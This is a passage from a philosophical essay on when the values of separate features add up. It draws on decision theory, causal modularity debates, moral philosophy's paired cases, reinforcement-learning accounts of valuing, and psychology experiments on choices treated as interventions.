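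*Conditional Utility, Utility Independence, and Utility Networks* (Shoham, 2013) illustrates the difference between the last two conditions with a person for whom being healthy and wealthy has a utility of 5, being only healthy 2, being only wealthy 1, and being neither 0. She prefers health whether or not she is wealthy, and wealth whether or not she is healthy, so each is utility independent of the other. She is then offered two gambles. The first gives each of the four combinations a probability of a quarter, for an expected utility of 2. The second gives her both or neither with equal probability, for an expected utility of 2.5. Both gambles give her an even chance of health and an even chance of wealth, yet she prefers the second, so her utility isn't additive. If having both had a utility of 3, the gambles would be equally good, and we could say that health adds 2 and wealth adds 1.

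We learn less from preferences among sure outcomes. Around 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that some additive function ranks all sure outcomes as a person does if three or more features matter to her, her preferences are continuous, and every group of features is preferentially independent of the rest. With only two features, her preferences must also meet a further condition. *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) explains this condition with a house buyer who trades floor space against price. If the buyer is indifferent to three suitably matched exchanges, she must be indifferent to a fourth.

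But an additive ranking doesn't guarantee additive utility. Suppose someone's utility is hectares of wetland multiplied by pairs of birds. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so log(hectares) + log(pairs) ranks sure outcomes in the same order as her utility does. If her utility were itself additive, two gambles with the same chances for each feature taken alone would have the same expected utility. But an even chance of one hectare with one pair or nine hectares with nine pairs has an expected utility of (1 + 81) / 2 = 41, while an even chance of one hectare with nine pairs or nine hectares with one pair has an expected utility of 9. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points to a related gap in some published papers, which justify additive scores by preferential independence alone, without the further conditions needed for differences between scores to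 measure strength of preference.

### Separate causes and separate values

Features that can be changed separately don't always have values that can be added up. If a shop sells shoes singly, a woman can buy the left or the right shoe without the other. A pair is worth 60 to her, and a single shoe is worth nothing. The right shoe therefore adds 60 if she has the left one and 0 if she doesn't, so it has no fixed value that could be added to the left shoe's.

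In the converse case, a woman values the wetland at 10 and thriving birds at 100. Her utility is 10 × wetland + 100 × birds, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. Each feature adds the same amount whether or not the other is present, so her utility is additive. It remains additive even if she believes that nobody could restore the wetland without helping the birds, because that belief affects only her probabilities.

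So neither kind of separateness implies the other. The shoe example is consistent with the feature claim, because valuing features separately requires only a definite tradeoff between them, and the buyer knows what a right shoe is worth to her once she has the left. The example does refute the stronger claim that a person gives every separately changeable feature a fixed number of points. The wetland example would count against the feature claim if real people had the values it describes.

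Derived values are harder to add up. Suppose the woman now cares only about whether the birds thrive, which she again values at 100, and the town can restore the wetland, control predators or do both. She believes the birds have a 0.8 chance of thriving if the town does both and a 0.2 chance otherwise. Doing nothing is therefore worth 20 to her, the wetland alone 20, predator control alone 20 and the two together 80. Neither measure alone improves on doing nothing, so if their values added up, the two together would also be worth only 20. Since she has only one end, the interaction comes entirely from her beliefs about causes.

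Other beliefs would give different results, even with the same end and the same values for doing nothing and doing both:

| What she believes | Neither | Wetland only | Predator control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The birds need both measures | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Each measure adds 0.3 to the birds' chance | 20 | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Each measure halves the risk that the birds fail | 20 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

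The values add up only on the middle row, where the wetland is worth 30 with or without predator control. On the bottom row, each measure works without the other and always reduces the risk by the same proportion. But the wetland adds 40 without predator control and 20 with it, because there is less risk left to halve. So even causes that operate independently can have derived values that don't add up.

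Derived values add up if the person's utility is additive across her ends and each cause changes the expected utility from each end by an amount that doesn't depend on the other causes. (They can also add up by coincidence, if an interaction affecting one end exactly cancels an interaction affecting another.) For ends that come in degrees, the second condition can fail even when each cause adds a fixed amount of the end. The wetland and the nest boxes might each bring ten pairs of birds regardless of the other, but if the second ten pairs matter less to her than the first ten, the values of the two measures won't add up.

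This makes the weight claim's prediction more precise than a fall in the woman's offer. In the top row, her offer for the wetland depends on how likely she thinks predator control is. At even odds the wetland is worth 30 to her, and news that the council has hired a trapper should double that to 60. In the bottom row, the same news should lower its value from 30 to 20. A person who had only learned that trappers are good for conservation would have no reason to raise her offer in one case and lower it in the other.

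### Tracing an interaction to a shared effect

An interaction between two values may therefore be a clue to a belief about causes. Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies among Objectives*, applies this idea by advising analysts to find out why someone's preferences about one objective depend on another, and then to redefine the objectives so that they depend on each other less. Morton describes a house buyer who wants a park or a swimming pool nearby but cares much less about the pool if there is a park. Both are places to exercise, so an analyst can remove the dependence by scoring houses on opportunities for exercise. Another of Morton's buyers values extra space in a cheap house, because she would have money left to give parties in it, but in an expensive house the space would only mean more cleaning.

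Vassend turns the method into a principle: if neither of two features causes the other and they have no effect in common, the value of one should often not depend on the other. A patient who judges orange juice separately from her medicine should stop doing so if she learns that the two together cause a nasty side effect. He would treat the shoes the same way, since a left and a right shoe together let someone walk in comfort. Causal beliefs would then determine which values may interact, but not what a person's ends are.

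A common measure of health benefit is hard to reconcile with this principle. Health economists often multiply the years a person lives by a factor for their quality. They do this, Morton explains, because extending life by no time is worth nothing, however good the patient's health. Suppose one treatment prolongs life and another relieves pain, and neither length nor pain affects the other. On this measure, lifelong relief is worth twice as much to someone with twenty years left as to someone with ten. Vassend could say that length and quality have a shared effect, the amount of healthy life, but that amount is their product, and it is odd to call a product an effect of the numbers multiplied. A person may reasonably have ends that interact for reasons unrelated to her causal model.

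### Composition without addition

The philosopher Paul Weirich argues that an ideally rational agent can choose without evaluating whole worlds, even if ends can interact. He starts from the norm that if she is indifferent between the consequences of two options, considered purely in themselves, she should also be indifferent between the whole worlds those options would produce. From this norm, and the assumption that she has utilities that reflect such indifference, he derives that these utilities are compositional, meaning that swapping one part of a world for another that she values equally doesn't change the value of the whole.

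An agent can rank her options by their consequences alone even if the values of a world's parts don't add up. Ranking requires much less than addition. Suppose the value of a world were the value of an option's consequences multiplied by the value of everything else. Improving the consequences from 2 to 3 would add 5 if everything else were worth 5, and 10 if everything else were worth 10. The improvement wouldn't add a fixed amount, but the agent could still rank her options this way.

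Weirich's argument concerns what an agent values for its own sake, so it doesn't cover the shoes, which the buyer wants for walking. They seem to break even this weaker rule because a spare left shoe and a right shoe are each worth nothing alone, yet only the right shoe completes a pair. His norm is more doubtful when an end's value seems to depend on its surroundings, as some moral philosophers think it can. The woman might be indifferent between two wetlands considered in themselves and still prefer to save the one that is the last in the county. Weirich's norm holds in her case only if being the last in the county counts as a consequence of saving it, and she can't know it is the last without looking at the rest of the county.

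## Philosophical arguments about valuing one feature at a time

Weirich's norm requires the woman to consider a wetland purely in itself, so she has to imagine it without the things that usually accompany it. Philosophers have used exercises like this for more than a century. Some ask what a thing would be worth if it existed alone, while others imagine changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed. In causal-model terms, each exercise is an imagined intervention. If people give firm verdicts even about changes they believe impossible, the feature claim is hard to defend.

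### Moore's isolated worlds

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore proposed testing whether things are good in themselves by asking whether they would still be good if they existed in complete isolation. He asked readers to imagine two worlds that nobody has ever seen or ever could see, one as beautiful as they could make it and the other a heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. In effect, he varied beauty while keeping the number of observers at zero, which separated beauty from its usual benefits to people.

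A reader who agrees with Moore seems to value beauty apart from its enjoyment in a case where she could never act on the preference. But people can separate beauty from enjoyment on a smaller scale, for instance by locking a painting in a vault, so she may be extending a preference she formed about cases like that. The verdict is also not very stable, since by the time he wrote *Ethics* (1912), Moore himself was inclined to think that nothing is good in itself unless it contains some feeling. Anyone who pictures the beautiful world is also, in a sense, looking at it, so she can't easily tell whether she has really imagined it without observers.

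Moore's test also doesn't measure what a thing adds to its surroundings. He held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, and he called such wholes organic unities. One of his examples is the awareness of a beautiful object. If the object alone were worth 1, the awareness alone 1 and the two together 50, Moore would credit the extra 48 to the whole and say each part is still worth 1. So the woman might value an isolated wetland at almost nothing and still have good reason to pay a lot for one with birds in it.

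### Changing one feature in a pair of cases

Moral philosophers more often compare two cases that are meant to differ in one respect. In a famous pair by James Rachels, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to inherit a fortune. Jones enters the bathroom with the same plan, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Rachels thinks the two men behave equally badly and infers that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

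*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* describes a pair of cases that supports the opposite conclusion. You are driving two injured people to hospital through the mountains. In the first case, a boulder is rolling towards Charlie, and if you stopped to free him, your passengers would die. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and you can get past only by pushing it onto Charlie. Woollard thinks it clear that you may drive on in the first case but may not push the boulder in the second, although either act would leave Charlie dead and your passengers alive. Anyone who takes Rachels's pair to prove that the difference between killing and letting die never matters in itself would have to accept, by the same reasoning, that this pair proves it does.

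Kagan (1988) argues in *The additive fallacy* that both inferences rest on a mistaken assumption that a factor which matters anywhere must make the same difference everywhere. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he traces this assumption to the idea that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from its features, and he asks why these should be added rather than, say, multiplied. If they were multiplied, a large difference in one feature would have no effect wherever another feature's contribution was zero. Warren Quinn's explanation of Rachels's pair fits this pattern. He argues that killing is harder to justify than letting die, but that this makes no difference in Rachels's pair because Jones has no justification at all. Comparing a pair of cases therefore shows how much a feature matters only against the background that both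 cases share.

Rachels meant his two cases to differ only in whether the man kills, but they may also differ in what the man could choose. Scott Hill objected in 2018 that Jones could either kill the boy or let him die, whereas Smith had no option of merely letting him die. Hill adds a case in which a man finds his cousin drowning and kills him anyway, and judges that this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones. Asking the woman to imagine the wetland without birds could also change more than intended, because she may explain their absence by imagining that the water is poisonous.

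### Reasons that depend on their setting

Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons generalises Kagan's point. On this view, a feature that is a reason for an action in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. In *Moral Reasons* (1993), Dancy gives the example of borrowing a book from a friend, which is normally a reason to return it to him. If you then discover that the friend stole it from the library, Dancy thinks you have no reason at all to return it to him, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's claim. Dancy keeps the feature fixed and changes its surroundings, which is the reverse of Moore's method.

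Someone who accepts only the weight claim can explain much of this. Giving a book back to the person who lent it usually returns it to its owner, and the reason to give it back disappears once you learn that it won't. Some of Dancy's critics similarly argue that the full reason was always that you had borrowed the book from its owner, and that this reason doesn't vary. To show that a person's ends depend on their setting, a holist needs a feature whose importance changes while the person's beliefs about its effects stay the same. The last wetland in the county might be an example.

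G. H. von Wright's definition of preference in *The Logic of Preference* (1963) holds other features fixed. A person prefers p to q, other things being equal, if she prefers p without q to q without p whenever all other features are the same on both sides, whatever those features are. With n other yes-or-no features, this requires 2ⁿ comparisons, or 256 for eight features, and she must prefer p without q in every one. Kagan's and Dancy's examples suggest that few preferences would meet this condition.

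Von Wright's method requires the features to be logically independent, which is a much weaker condition than being separately changeable. To prefer the wetland to the birds in his sense, a woman must rank a wetland without birds above birds without a wetland, with the same reeds in both, even if she believes that reeds grow only where it is wet. She has to imagine each feature being set regardless of what normally causes it, whereas a single intervention, do(wetland = restored), would let the reeds and birds change as a result. If she says in everyday speech that she would like a wetland, other things being equal, she may mean that she would want one even if it brought no birds, or only that she wants one if nothing unrelated gets worse. Only the first meaning would show that the wetland is an end for her.

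Moore and von Wright both ask for judgments about changes that a person may believe impossible, but neither shows that ordinary people have such judgments. The examples from Rachels, Woollard and Dancy could all happen, so they don't test the feature claim on changes believed impossible, where it is most likely to fail. Even a quick answer might mislead us, because the woman asked about a wetland without birds could just be reporting the pleasure she usually takes in wetlands.

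### Causes that nobody can change alone

When she imagines such a wetland, she treats her causal model as modular. Cartwright, who denies that all causal systems are modular, distinguishes two versions of the condition. In the first, for any effect there could be another system with all the same laws except a new one that fixes that effect at a chosen value. Cartwright sees no grounds for assuming this, but she directs her main argument at the second version, in which each effect has a cause of its own that can move it to any value without affecting the rest. If effects are sums of their causes, the second version requires laws of the form

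x₁ = u₁,
x₂ = a·x₁ + u₂,

and so on. Here a is the strength of x₁'s influence on x₂, and each u is a separate handle on one feature, which varies independently of the other handles and isn't always zero.

Cartwright's counterexample to universal modularity is a toaster. When the toast is done, a lever moves forward, which pushes the rack open and breaks the circuit. The rack is bolted to the lever, so it can't be moved separately. Cartwright denies that the bolt counts as the rack's own special cause, because it explains why the toaster obeys these laws and is not one of the causes operating under them. She adds that if modularity were universal, any bomb that could be built could also be defused.

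Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, start from the idea that we can use causes to manipulate their effects. They argue that anyone who accepts this idea must also accept the causal Markov condition, which says that once we know a feature's direct causes, we can learn more about it only from its effects. Modularity connects the two, because if each causal rule describes a distinct mechanism, someone could interfere with one mechanism without changing the others.

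Hausman responds to cases like the toaster by arguing that the lever's movement is only part of what causes the rack to open and the circuit to break. The remaining causes of the two effects differ, since something could jam the rack without affecting the circuit. Cartwright objects that such disturbances often destroy the connection between lever and rack, whereas modularity requires something that works alongside the lever and can move the rack to any chosen position.

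In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, Hausman and Woodward (2004) respond to Cartwright's criticisms by acknowledging gaps in their argument and rebuilding it. In *From metaphysics to method*, Cartwright (2006) still considers their proof invalid. She also says that it starts from the idea that any relation which passes a certain test is causal, not from the idea that causes can be used to manipulate effects. In *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, Steel (2006) agrees that the argument is invalid and doubts that a valid version would give the Markov condition much support.

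If Hausman and Woodward are right, a preference between two causally related features, other things being equal, concerns something that an intervention could in principle bring about, though the town might not be able to afford it. If Cartwright is right, some of these preferences concern things that could not happen in the system at hand. A person who wants the rack to open without the lever moving must be thinking of a different toaster, and then other things aren't equal. Yet people can often tell which of two inseparable features matters to them. This person surely knows that she cares about the rack, which holds her toast, and not about the lever.

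Cartwright also describes what medical researchers do when they can't change one thing alone. Taking a medicine makes patients hopeful, and hope may help them recover. Researchers give a control group a dummy pill and compare the results, rather than search for a way to give the drug without the hope. Similarly, if a wetland with birds is worth 110 to the woman and the same birds in nest boxes are worth 100, we can subtract to find that the wetland adds 10. This gives the same answer as Moore's isolation test only if the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its parts. If the wetland and its birds form an organic unity, the wetland might be worth nothing alone and still add 10.

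### Values in the way a person divides up her options

A person can't weigh every feature of a lunch or a landscape, so her judgment of it depends heavily on which features she considers. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), argues that this selection is part of what the person values. The paper's example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes that she should keep meat and dairy apart, and her conscious thoughts and emotions fit her new beliefs. But when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still divides her days at sunset. If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she would eat different meals.

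Aronowitz makes the idea precise with reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program, or perhaps a brain, learns from rewards how to act. The learner's state space is the set of situations and actions that it tells apart. In one basic method, Q-learning, the learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and updates it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[R + γ·max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

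R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The constant α controls how quickly the Q-values change, and γ controls the weight given to later rewards. The Q-values depend on how the learner divides up the world, even if the reward does not. If Masha classes two lunches as "dairy", they share one Q-value, even if she would enjoy one far more.

The simplest theory of value in this framework places all of a learner's values in explicit quantities such as R. The state space is only a tool that a designer could derive from the rewards. Aronowitz illustrates this with machines in hedge mazes. A machine that trims the hedges has to represent their height, one that only needs to escape can use a flat grid, and one that clears the paths has to represent where the obstacles are and how much they weigh. For each machine, the designer looks for the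 state space with the highest value of representation. This is the expected utility of the best plan the machine could make with that state space, minus a penalty for using it. An observer shown only the three state spaces could guess which machine had which job, but the state spaces would only reflect the machines' values, because the designer derived them from the rewards.

Aronowitz argues that human divisions don't arise this way. They contain information about values that nobody could work out from a person's current rewards, and they have their own causes, which we can understand. She cites an experiment in which French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, while German tends to keep the same one, and the French speakers were more likely to mark a new event at those points.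 Other divisions, such as the one between indoors and outdoors, are common to nearly everyone. Masha's divisions come from her past. Aronowitz knows of no study that looks for old values in people's present divisions, but she thinks they are likely to survive there because memories are slow to update. Revising every division whenever a value changed would also take a lot of work, so a creature with limited time may be better off not trying.

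She concludes that the divisions are part of valuing. In her view, Masha is ambivalent about mixing meat and dairy, and could resolve this by changing either how she plans or what she explicitly wants. Under the simpler theory, Masha could resolve it only by changing how she plans.

This supports the feature claim to the extent that Aronowitz denies that what people value is cleanly separate from how they represent the world. But the feature claim concerns beliefs about what can be changed separately, and Aronowitz traces how people divide up the world to grammar, architecture, habit and upbringing. Masha, for example, presumably knew as a child that one could add cheese to a meat dish.

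Another of Aronowitz's examples counts against the feature claim. Hamza always picks the option he thinks best for birds, and he knows windows with a visible coating are much safer for them. But when he shops for windows, he compares only single and double panes. He has every reason to believe he could change the coating by itself, but he doesn't treat it as a separate consideration. If he regularly overlooks what matters to birds, Aronowitz would say that part of him doesn't care about them.

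### Replies from Hume and Jeffrey

A Humean would say that Masha has only kept an old habit of attention and that Hamza is only bad at shopping, not that she has a further value or that he lacks one. This explains the same facts about the lunches and the windows. The two accounts differ mainly over what people ought to revise, as another of Aronowitz's examples shows. Zaid doesn't care about birds, but by making plans with his brother he picks up his brother's bird-focused way of dividing the world. Aronowitz thinks this gives Zaid some reason to start caring about birds, though she isn't sure that others will find this intuitive. A Humean would say that he has gained only a habit. The weakest step in Aronowitz's argument is from the claim that people's divisions of the world are evidence of their values to the claim that making those divisions is part of valuing. A division may be evidence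 of what someone used to value, but it doesn't follow that they still value it.

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory makes a person's divisions irrelevant to how good each option is. The desirability of an option A is the average desirability of the ways it could turn out, weighted by their probabilities:

des(A) = ∑ P(Aᵢ | A) · des(Aᵢ)

The answer is the same however she divides A into parts. Suppose a shop stocks equal numbers of single- and double-pane windows, that a quarter of each kind are coated, and that Hamza's desirabilities are as follows:

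| | Coated | Uncoated | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double pane | 90 | 50 | 60 |
| Single pane | 80 | 40 | 50 |

A double-pane window chosen at random is worth 60 to him, whether he calculates this by dividing the windows by coating or by something else, such as price. He goes wrong because he never considers asking for a coated window, which would be worth 85 even if he left the panes to chance. An ideal agent would compare all the options, so it wouldn't matter which question she asked first. Aronowitz accepts this, and says her argument applies only to agents with limited computational power. She also points out that in Savage's theory, an option's value can depend on how the possibilities are divided.

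Jeffrey's theory slightly supports the feature claim. Calculating P(Aᵢ | A) means dividing by the probability of A, so the desirability of an outcome with a probability of zero is undefined. If the woman is certain that there will never be a wetland without birds, the theory gives her no value for one, and so no tradeoff that involves it. But a chance of one in a billion is enough for it to have a value, and that value could be anything. The theory also allows the separation to come from a disease that kills the birds, whereas the feature claim requires an action, such as removing them.

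### When features that go together come apart

Sometimes features go together so reliably that people hardly notice they are distinct. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) uses happiness as an example. In surveys, Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people report how meaningful their lives are. Alexander imagines a child who learns the word "happiness" from easy cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. These cases don't determine whether happiness consists of satisfaction or of positive emotion. If she later hears about a satisfied Finn with few positive emotions and a dissatisfied Costa Rican with many, she will still have an opinion about who is happier. Alexander suspects that her opinion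 comes from accidental differences in how people learn the concept. Two people might agree on 99.9 per cent of questions about happiness and never discover that they would disagree about this one.

If he is right, the child's way of weighing satisfaction against emotion was in place before she had any reason to think that one could occur without the other, which counts against the feature claim. But Alexander also describes moral dilemmas for which he has no ready answer. He compares his principles to train lines that share a track through familiar territory and then diverge towards destinations he dislikes. One reader objected that if he had no settled moral system, neither destination should disgust him. Another, gjm, replied that a person can have strong immediate reactions without knowing what his considered judgement would be. If so, Alexander had two concerns but no way of weighing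 one against the other.

People also differ in how they respond to learning that two features have separated. In *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics*, Alexander suggests that people evolved to like green places because plants meant food. People can now get food far from any plants, for example by having a pizza delivered to a concrete car park. Someone might decide that the liking is obsolete, while an environmentalist wants to preserve nature whether or not it benefits anyone. Both know that people no longer need to be near greenery to find food, so this knowledge alone doesn't determine what they value.

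Stuart Armstrong, who wants machines to extend human moral categories to new cases, uses the term "model splintering" for when a person moves to a richer model of the world and her old preferences no longer have a clear meaning in it. Suppose a factory handles only smooth red cubes that contain palladium and furry blue eggs that contain vanadium. A worker who likes red things and one who likes cubes will make the same choices until a furry red egg arrives. A richer model doesn't always splinter preferences. If some of the cubes turn out to be reddish purple, every natural way of extending the old preference still favours the cubes. A preference splinters when natural ways of extending it lead to different choices about something that might turn up.

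The human example in Armstrong's slides, *"Generalised" models*, is a Croatian in the 1980s who is both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. Armstrong places him beside the phrase "strong underdefined preferences". When Croatia declared independence in 1991, the man's loyalties to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia came into conflict.

According to the feature claim, he began to rank these loyalties when he came to believe that he could keep one without the other. But he could have believed in 1985 that Croatia might one day leave Yugoslavia without knowing which side he would take, and formed the preference only when he had to choose. Or he could have been sure that Yugoslavia would last and have always known that he was a Croatian first. Neither history fits the feature claim. If he insisted in 1991 that he had always put Croatia first, we couldn't tell which history was true, because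 he might sincerely say so in either case.

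## Experiments on whether choices follow causal structure

Psychologists can influence people's causal beliefs in a laboratory and see whether their choices change, whereas nobody controlled what the Croatian believed in 1985. They usually also give participants a goal, such as more vaccine or a healthy weight. Their experiments can therefore support the weight claim, but they give participants little opportunity to acquire a new goal.

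### Choice as an imagined intervention

Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, suggest that people make deliberate decisions by imagining interventions on a simplified causal model. The model links a person's options to the outcomes that matter to her and leaves out most other features. She imagines taking each option and compares the results she would expect. Because she treats her action as an intervention, she does not take it as evidence of its usual causes.

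Suppose a survey of garden ponds finds frogs at 80 of every 100 ponds with reeds and at 30 of every 100 without. Reeds might shelter frogs, or people who love wildlife might tend both to plant reeds and to keep their cats indoors, with only the cats making a difference to the frogs. The survey figures fit both explanations. A pond owner who wants frogs and goes by the figures alone would plant reeds either way. If she instead considers what planting them would cause, she would plant them only if she thinks reeds shelter frogs, because planting them wouldn't bring her cat indoors.

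Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* reports four experiments on this difference. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure of a scenario rather than on the statistical relation between actions and outcomes. The other two compared choices with interventions. In the pond example, one could ask people how likely it is that their cat would be indoors if they happened to have reeds, if a contractor had planted reeds by mistake, or if they chose to plant them. Happening to have reeds is evidence of a love of wildlife, so it makes an indoor cat more likely, while the contractor's mistake is no such evidence. Hagmayer and Sloman found that participants treated choices and interventions similarly. Participants could instead have treated choices as evidence, since people often do choose to plant reeds because they love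 wildlife.

These results suggest that people distinguish causes from mere associations when they choose. But the participants made single decisions about hypothetical scenarios, and when a scenario explains why reeds and frogs go together, participants have much less to work out for themselves.

In *Causal reasoning in decision making*, Saito and Shimazaki (2010) independently tested the theory on cases where one cause has two effects. They also found that people's estimates after a choice resembled their estimates after an intervention, but these estimates didn't reflect how common the shared cause was. If an owner plants reeds on a whim, the chance that her cat is indoors should still be higher in a town where 80 per cent of people love wildlife than in one where 20 per cent do. When Saito and Shimazaki varied the strength of the causal links instead, participants neglected the shared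 cause. People may therefore know which inferences an intervention rules out without using all the quantities needed to calculate an expected value.

People don't always treat their own actions as interventions, either. A man who reads that fast walkers live longer might speed up and then take his pace as a sign of good health. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, studied this mistake in four experiments in which participants tracked dots. They argue that people can deceive themselves this way only when the situation is vague enough for them to see an action as something they merely observed. What a person wants to be true then affects how she represents her own choice.

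### Changing a system that people have learned

In *Causal Induction Enables Adaptive Decision Making*, Meder and Hagmayer (2009) let people learn about a system by acting on it, then changed it without warning. Sixty students in Göttingen tried to get as much vaccine as possible from imaginary bacteria. Two genes, A and B, each added 100 units when active. In each round, a student could apply substance L or substance W, or do nothing. W could activate only B. For the 20 students in the "chain" group, L could activate A, and A could then activate B a second later. For the 40 in the "direct" groups, L acted on each gene separately and both came on at once. Nobody told the students which structure they had.

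After 100 rounds with feedback, every group was choosing L about three quarters of the time. Meder and Hagmayer then introduced a new substance that always activated A and gave the students ten more rounds without feedback. In the chain, A activated B three times out of four, so the new substance was worth 100 + 0.75 × 100 = 175 units, compared with 131 for L. In the direct groups it was worth 100, less than L.

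A second experiment, with 48 students, added a gene C that was worth 50 units and responded only to W. In the last ten rounds, the bacteria had no gene A. In the chain group, L could activate B only through A, so L had become worthless and students should have switched to W. In the direct group, L could still activate B and remained the better choice.

| Group | Option to work out | Its true value | Average estimate | Value of the best alternative | Times chosen out of 10 |
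|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, first experiment | New substance | 175 | 140 | 131 | 7.8 |
| Direct, weaker links | New substance | 100 | 112 | 130 | 4.2 |
| Direct, stronger links | New substance | 100 | 114 | 152 | 3.3 |
| Chain, second experiment | L without gene A | 0 | 38 | 40 | 2.8 |
| Direct, second experiment | L without gene A | 70 | 67 | 40 | 5.5 |

In both experiments, the groups' choices differed in the direction the causal structures implied. In the first, 70 per cent of the chain group preferred the new substance, compared with 33 per cent of the direct groups. All the students had heard the same announcement about the substance, so the announcement's wording can't explain the difference.

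Some students chose badly because they had learned the wrong structure. When the students later saw diagrams of both structures, 17 of the 20 in the chain group and 29 of the 40 in the direct groups picked the right one. If each student had valued the new substance according to the diagram they picked, the average estimates would have been about 164 in the chain group and 119 in the direct groups. The actual averages were 140 and 113. The chain group therefore gave the new substance less credit for activating B than their chosen diagrams implied, although the average estimates were on the correct side of L's value.

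The second experiment was harder. Only a third of the students drew exactly the right diagram, and about 40 per cent drew one inconsistent with what they had seen. Students in the direct group split their choices almost evenly between L and W, even though they rated L higher. Meder and Hagmayer suggest that some preferred the safer option, since W gave 50 units with probability 0.8 while L gave 100 with probability 0.7.

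Meder and Hagmayer argue that a reinforcement learner, which only updates stored values from feedback, couldn't have produced these results. That is true if it stores a value for each substance or gene, but it could instead store a value for each situation it has seen. In the chain group, A was often active alone for a second before B came on, and that situation led to 175 units on average. In the direct groups, the same situation led to 100. Somebody who recalled these values when told about the new substance would choose correctly without any belief about what activates B. In the second experiment, remembering the rounds in which L had failed to activate A would work just as well.

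An earlier experiment by the same two psychologists, summarised in the 2009 paper, avoids this problem. They gave students different beliefs about the causal structure at the start, then showed them all the same results. The students drew very different conclusions and reacted differently when the system changed. Stored experience can't explain these differences, because it was the same for every student. In a longer article, *Repeated causal decision making*, Hagmayer and Meder report the same influence of prior beliefs and find that people also revise those beliefs after seeing the results of their decisions. These findings are some of the best evidence for the weight claim, although they come from simple systems in which students had no reason to want anything but vaccine.

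### Causal information about familiar things

Most people already have opinions about diet and money, unlike the imaginary bacteria used in some experiments. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) asked American adults on a website for paid tasks to advise Jane, a new college student who wants to avoid gaining weight while still having fun, making friends and finding time to study. They could recommend a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends or watching less television. The researchers counted diet as correct because it was the most direct cause of weight change. Of the 1,718 people in the analysis, about a third saw only the question, a third also read a text about the causes of weight gain, and a third saw the same information as a diagram. People given causal information chose diet less often than those who saw only the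 question.

The second experiment, on managing diabetes, compared people with and without personal experience of the disease. Causal information improved the decisions of people without experience but worsened those of people with it. In a third experiment, it lowered the confidence of experienced people and raised that of the others. A fourth indicated that participants could use causal models, and that the harm may come from feeling familiar with a subject rather than from knowing about it.

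*Causal information changes how we reason* (2025) describes a follow-up in which people were asked to explain their answers. The paper covers 337 American adults, who each answered four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes. For each question, they saw a text, a diagram or neither, chosen at random. Participants answered correctly 61.6 per cent of the time with no information, 53.5 per cent with text and 50.1 per cent with a diagram.

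Many of the explanations mentioned things the researchers left out of their diagrams. One participant thought that walking would improve Jane's mood and that giving up her social life would make her less likely to walk. Another rejected medication because "we're overmedicating people". Participants also disagreed about how hard it is to keep to a healthy diet. These people may well have been using causal models to choose, but their models included more than the researchers' did, or they had different goals. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't directly measure how far choices depart from causal beliefs.

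Even so, the result fits poorly with a simple version of the weight claim. Of the people who saw information about body weight, 67 per cent said that it matched their own beliefs, so it probably changed few of those beliefs. If such information still alters choices, it may do so by drawing attention to some considerations and away from others, which would fit the view that people construct preferences on the spot. People with prior knowledge or experience gave better answers when they saw no information, but not when they saw a diagram. Among people who saw a diagram, only those who relied entirely on it were reliably more accurate. The researchers suspect that people find it hard to reconcile new information with what they already know.

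Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, thinks that studies like these required too little reasoning from causal diagrams. Many of the wrong answers were implausible, such as fast-forwarding through television commercials to keep a healthy weight, and participants could often find the right answer by looking for it in the diagram. Müller instead asked people to judge ways of trimming horses' hooves, a subject few of them would know. Most of the options would help, but they acted at different points in a causal chain. Similarly, if a car has oil in its coolant, flushing the cooling system removes the oil for a while, but replacing the deformed gasket that lets it in solves the problem.

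Participants were slightly less sceptical of the indirect solutions when they saw more detail about the mechanisms, or saw the mechanisms among other influences, but they still clearly preferred to treat symptoms. So causal information may have little effect even when the subject is unfamiliar. Preferring direct solutions can be sensible, though. A solution that requires three steps to succeed, each with a probability of 0.8, works about half the time. Müller cites evidence that people expect effects to weaken along a chain even when the effects stay the same strength. Müller also cites studies in which people did choose to act on root causes, especially with long-term goals in mind. Without knowing how likely each participant thought each step was to succeed, we can't tell whether the preference for treating symptoms went against their causal beliefs or followed from them.

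In de Font-Reaulx's formula, extra steps in a chain inflate the value of its first link, but extra steps may have the opposite effect on people. According to earlier work that Müller discusses, people may mistake extra steps in a diagram for further causes that must all be present, and so judge the link weaker. Müller's participants shifted slightly in the opposite direction, perhaps because the detail convinced them that the indirect solutions would work.

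### Choosing between conflicting models

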